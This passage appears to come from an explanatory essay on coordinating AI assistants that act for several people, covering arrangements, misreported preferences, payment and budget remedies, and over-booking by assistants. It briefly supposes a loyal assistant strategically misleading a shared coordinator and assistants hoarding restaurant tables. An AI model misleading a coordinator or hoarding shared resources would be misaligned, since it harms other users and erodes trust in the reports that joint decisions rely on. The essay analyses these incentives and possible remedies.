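| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One assistant per person | Each person has someone on their side, and private notes can stay separate | Assistants override each other or act before reading messages |
| A coordinator | It can compare everyone's needs and remember who gave way | It sees everyone's information, and everyone has to use it |
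| An agent that ranks its users | Conflicts have a predictable answer | The same people may always lose |
| A neutral go-between | People can reveal what they would hide from each other | One refusal blocks a change, and outsiders have no say |

These arrangements can be combined. Maya, Tom and Daniel could keep their own assistants, have a simple coordinator track only how often each person gave way, and use a go-between when someone thinks a better plan exists.

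### Why people exaggerate

A coordinator that adds up people's losses has to find out what they are, and this gives everyone a reason to exaggerate. Suppose Maya would lose 2 if the group chose Monday, and Daniel would lose 3 if it chose Friday. If both answer truthfully, the coordinator picks Monday. If Maya claims she would lose 4, it picks Friday. She avoids a loss of 2, Daniel loses 3, and the group is worse off by 1. If Daniel expects this, he may claim that he would lose 10 on Friday, and soon the coordinator can't rely on the losses people report.

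A better formula for combining people's preferences can't entirely remove the incentive to misrepresent them. The December 2020 version of *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* applies a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to machines that learn from several people. When people can have any preferences, a rule without random choice must either let one person dictate the result, limit it to two possible outcomes, or sometimes reward people for acting against their true preferences. Rules that include chance face a similar restriction.

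The same paper also gives an algorithm that quickly calculates the most useful way to mislead a common method of learning preferences. A purely loyal assistant could run a similar algorithm for each of Maya's meetings. CalBench assumes that agents report truthfully, so the program that adds up everyone's costs might not repeat its excellent results if assistants misled it in this way.

There are several ways to limit exaggeration:

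- **Payments.** A person who changes the result pays for the loss this causes to others. If Maya's false claim moves the meeting to Friday, she pays 3 to avoid a loss of 2, so she does better by telling the truth. This makes sense for companies that share a conference hall, but most colleagues would find it strange.
- **A fixed budget.** Everyone gets the same number of points, say ten, to spread over the times they want to avoid. Maya can then exaggerate about Monday only by saying less about other days. But like a cap on anyone's weight, this is unfair to people whose losses really are larger.
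- **Choices with consequences.** The coordinator relies on what people do when the choice affects them directly. If Maya says she can't do early calls but regularly takes them with her own clients, her behaviour is better evidence than her claim.
- **Shared control.** People take turns making the choice themselves, and the machine learns from what they pick. Someone who picks a restaurant only to mislead the machine has to eat there.

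The last two work because lying has a cost. In the December paper, a person chooses what to do by adding up

β × (value of the choice itself) + (value of what the machine does later)

where β is how much the choice itself matters. Suppose all values are whole numbers and none is above M. A misleading choice is worth at least 1 less than the best honest one, so it costs at least β. If it can improve the machine's later decision by at most M, lying never pays once β is above M.

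Smaller drawbacks to voting dishonestly also make it worthwhile less often. The paper considers three people voting on three options, with ties settled at random. When the vote has no other consequences, a voter can gain by voting dishonestly for a third of the possible preferences. When the voter's own choice matters as much as the group's, that share falls to a ninth.

Behaviour isn't perfect evidence, however, since Maya may take those early calls under pressure, as she does her manager's late meetings. An assistant that follows honesty rules can also pass on a false claim in good faith, for example if Maya tells it that Mondays are impossible when they aren't.

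### Speculative bookings

An assistant can also exaggerate its user's needs by booking more than she will use. If Maya holds three tables and cancels two, the restaurants may lose out, and other diners may find everything full.

Suppose a neighbourhood has 30 tables on a Saturday night and 30 groups who each want one. Every group gets a table if each assistant books only one, but if the first ten assistants each hold three, the other twenty groups can't book. An hour before dinner, the ten assistants release the twenty tables they don't need. If half of the waiting groups have made other plans by then, ten tables stay empty and ten groups miss the dinner they wanted. The next week, the groups that missed out have a good reason to hold three tables as well.

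Even the groups that are still waiting may not find the free tables efficiently. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studied a similar problem with computer servers. Nine agents each had one job left. One server, which had just recovered from a failure, could take six jobs and the other could take two, so eight of the nine agents could have finished.

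When Claude Haiku 5.5 agents learned both that the first server was working again and that it would stay available, all nine chose it in all 24 runs. Only six of the nine jobs got done each time, and the second server stood idle. Any one agent that chose the second server instead would have been certain to finish its job, rather than having a two-in-three chance. Restaurant assistants that all receive the same alert about a cancelled table could make the same mistake.

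Ezaki and colleagues also gave agents numbers without telling them what the numbers were for. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups spread out more and finished more jobs when their members had different numbers than when all members had the same one. A booking platform could coordinate assistants more directly by keeping a waiting list and offering each free table to one party at a time.

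The platform is also in the best position to prevent excessive holds. It could allow each group one table for a given evening, or make holds expire after fifteen minutes unless someone confirms them. Short holds can be legitimate, since Maya's assistant may need to ask whether the restaurant can handle Priya's allergy before it commits. Even with these limits, an assistant could hold one table on each of three platforms, so the platforms would have to share some information about who is booking, or rely on cancellation fees.
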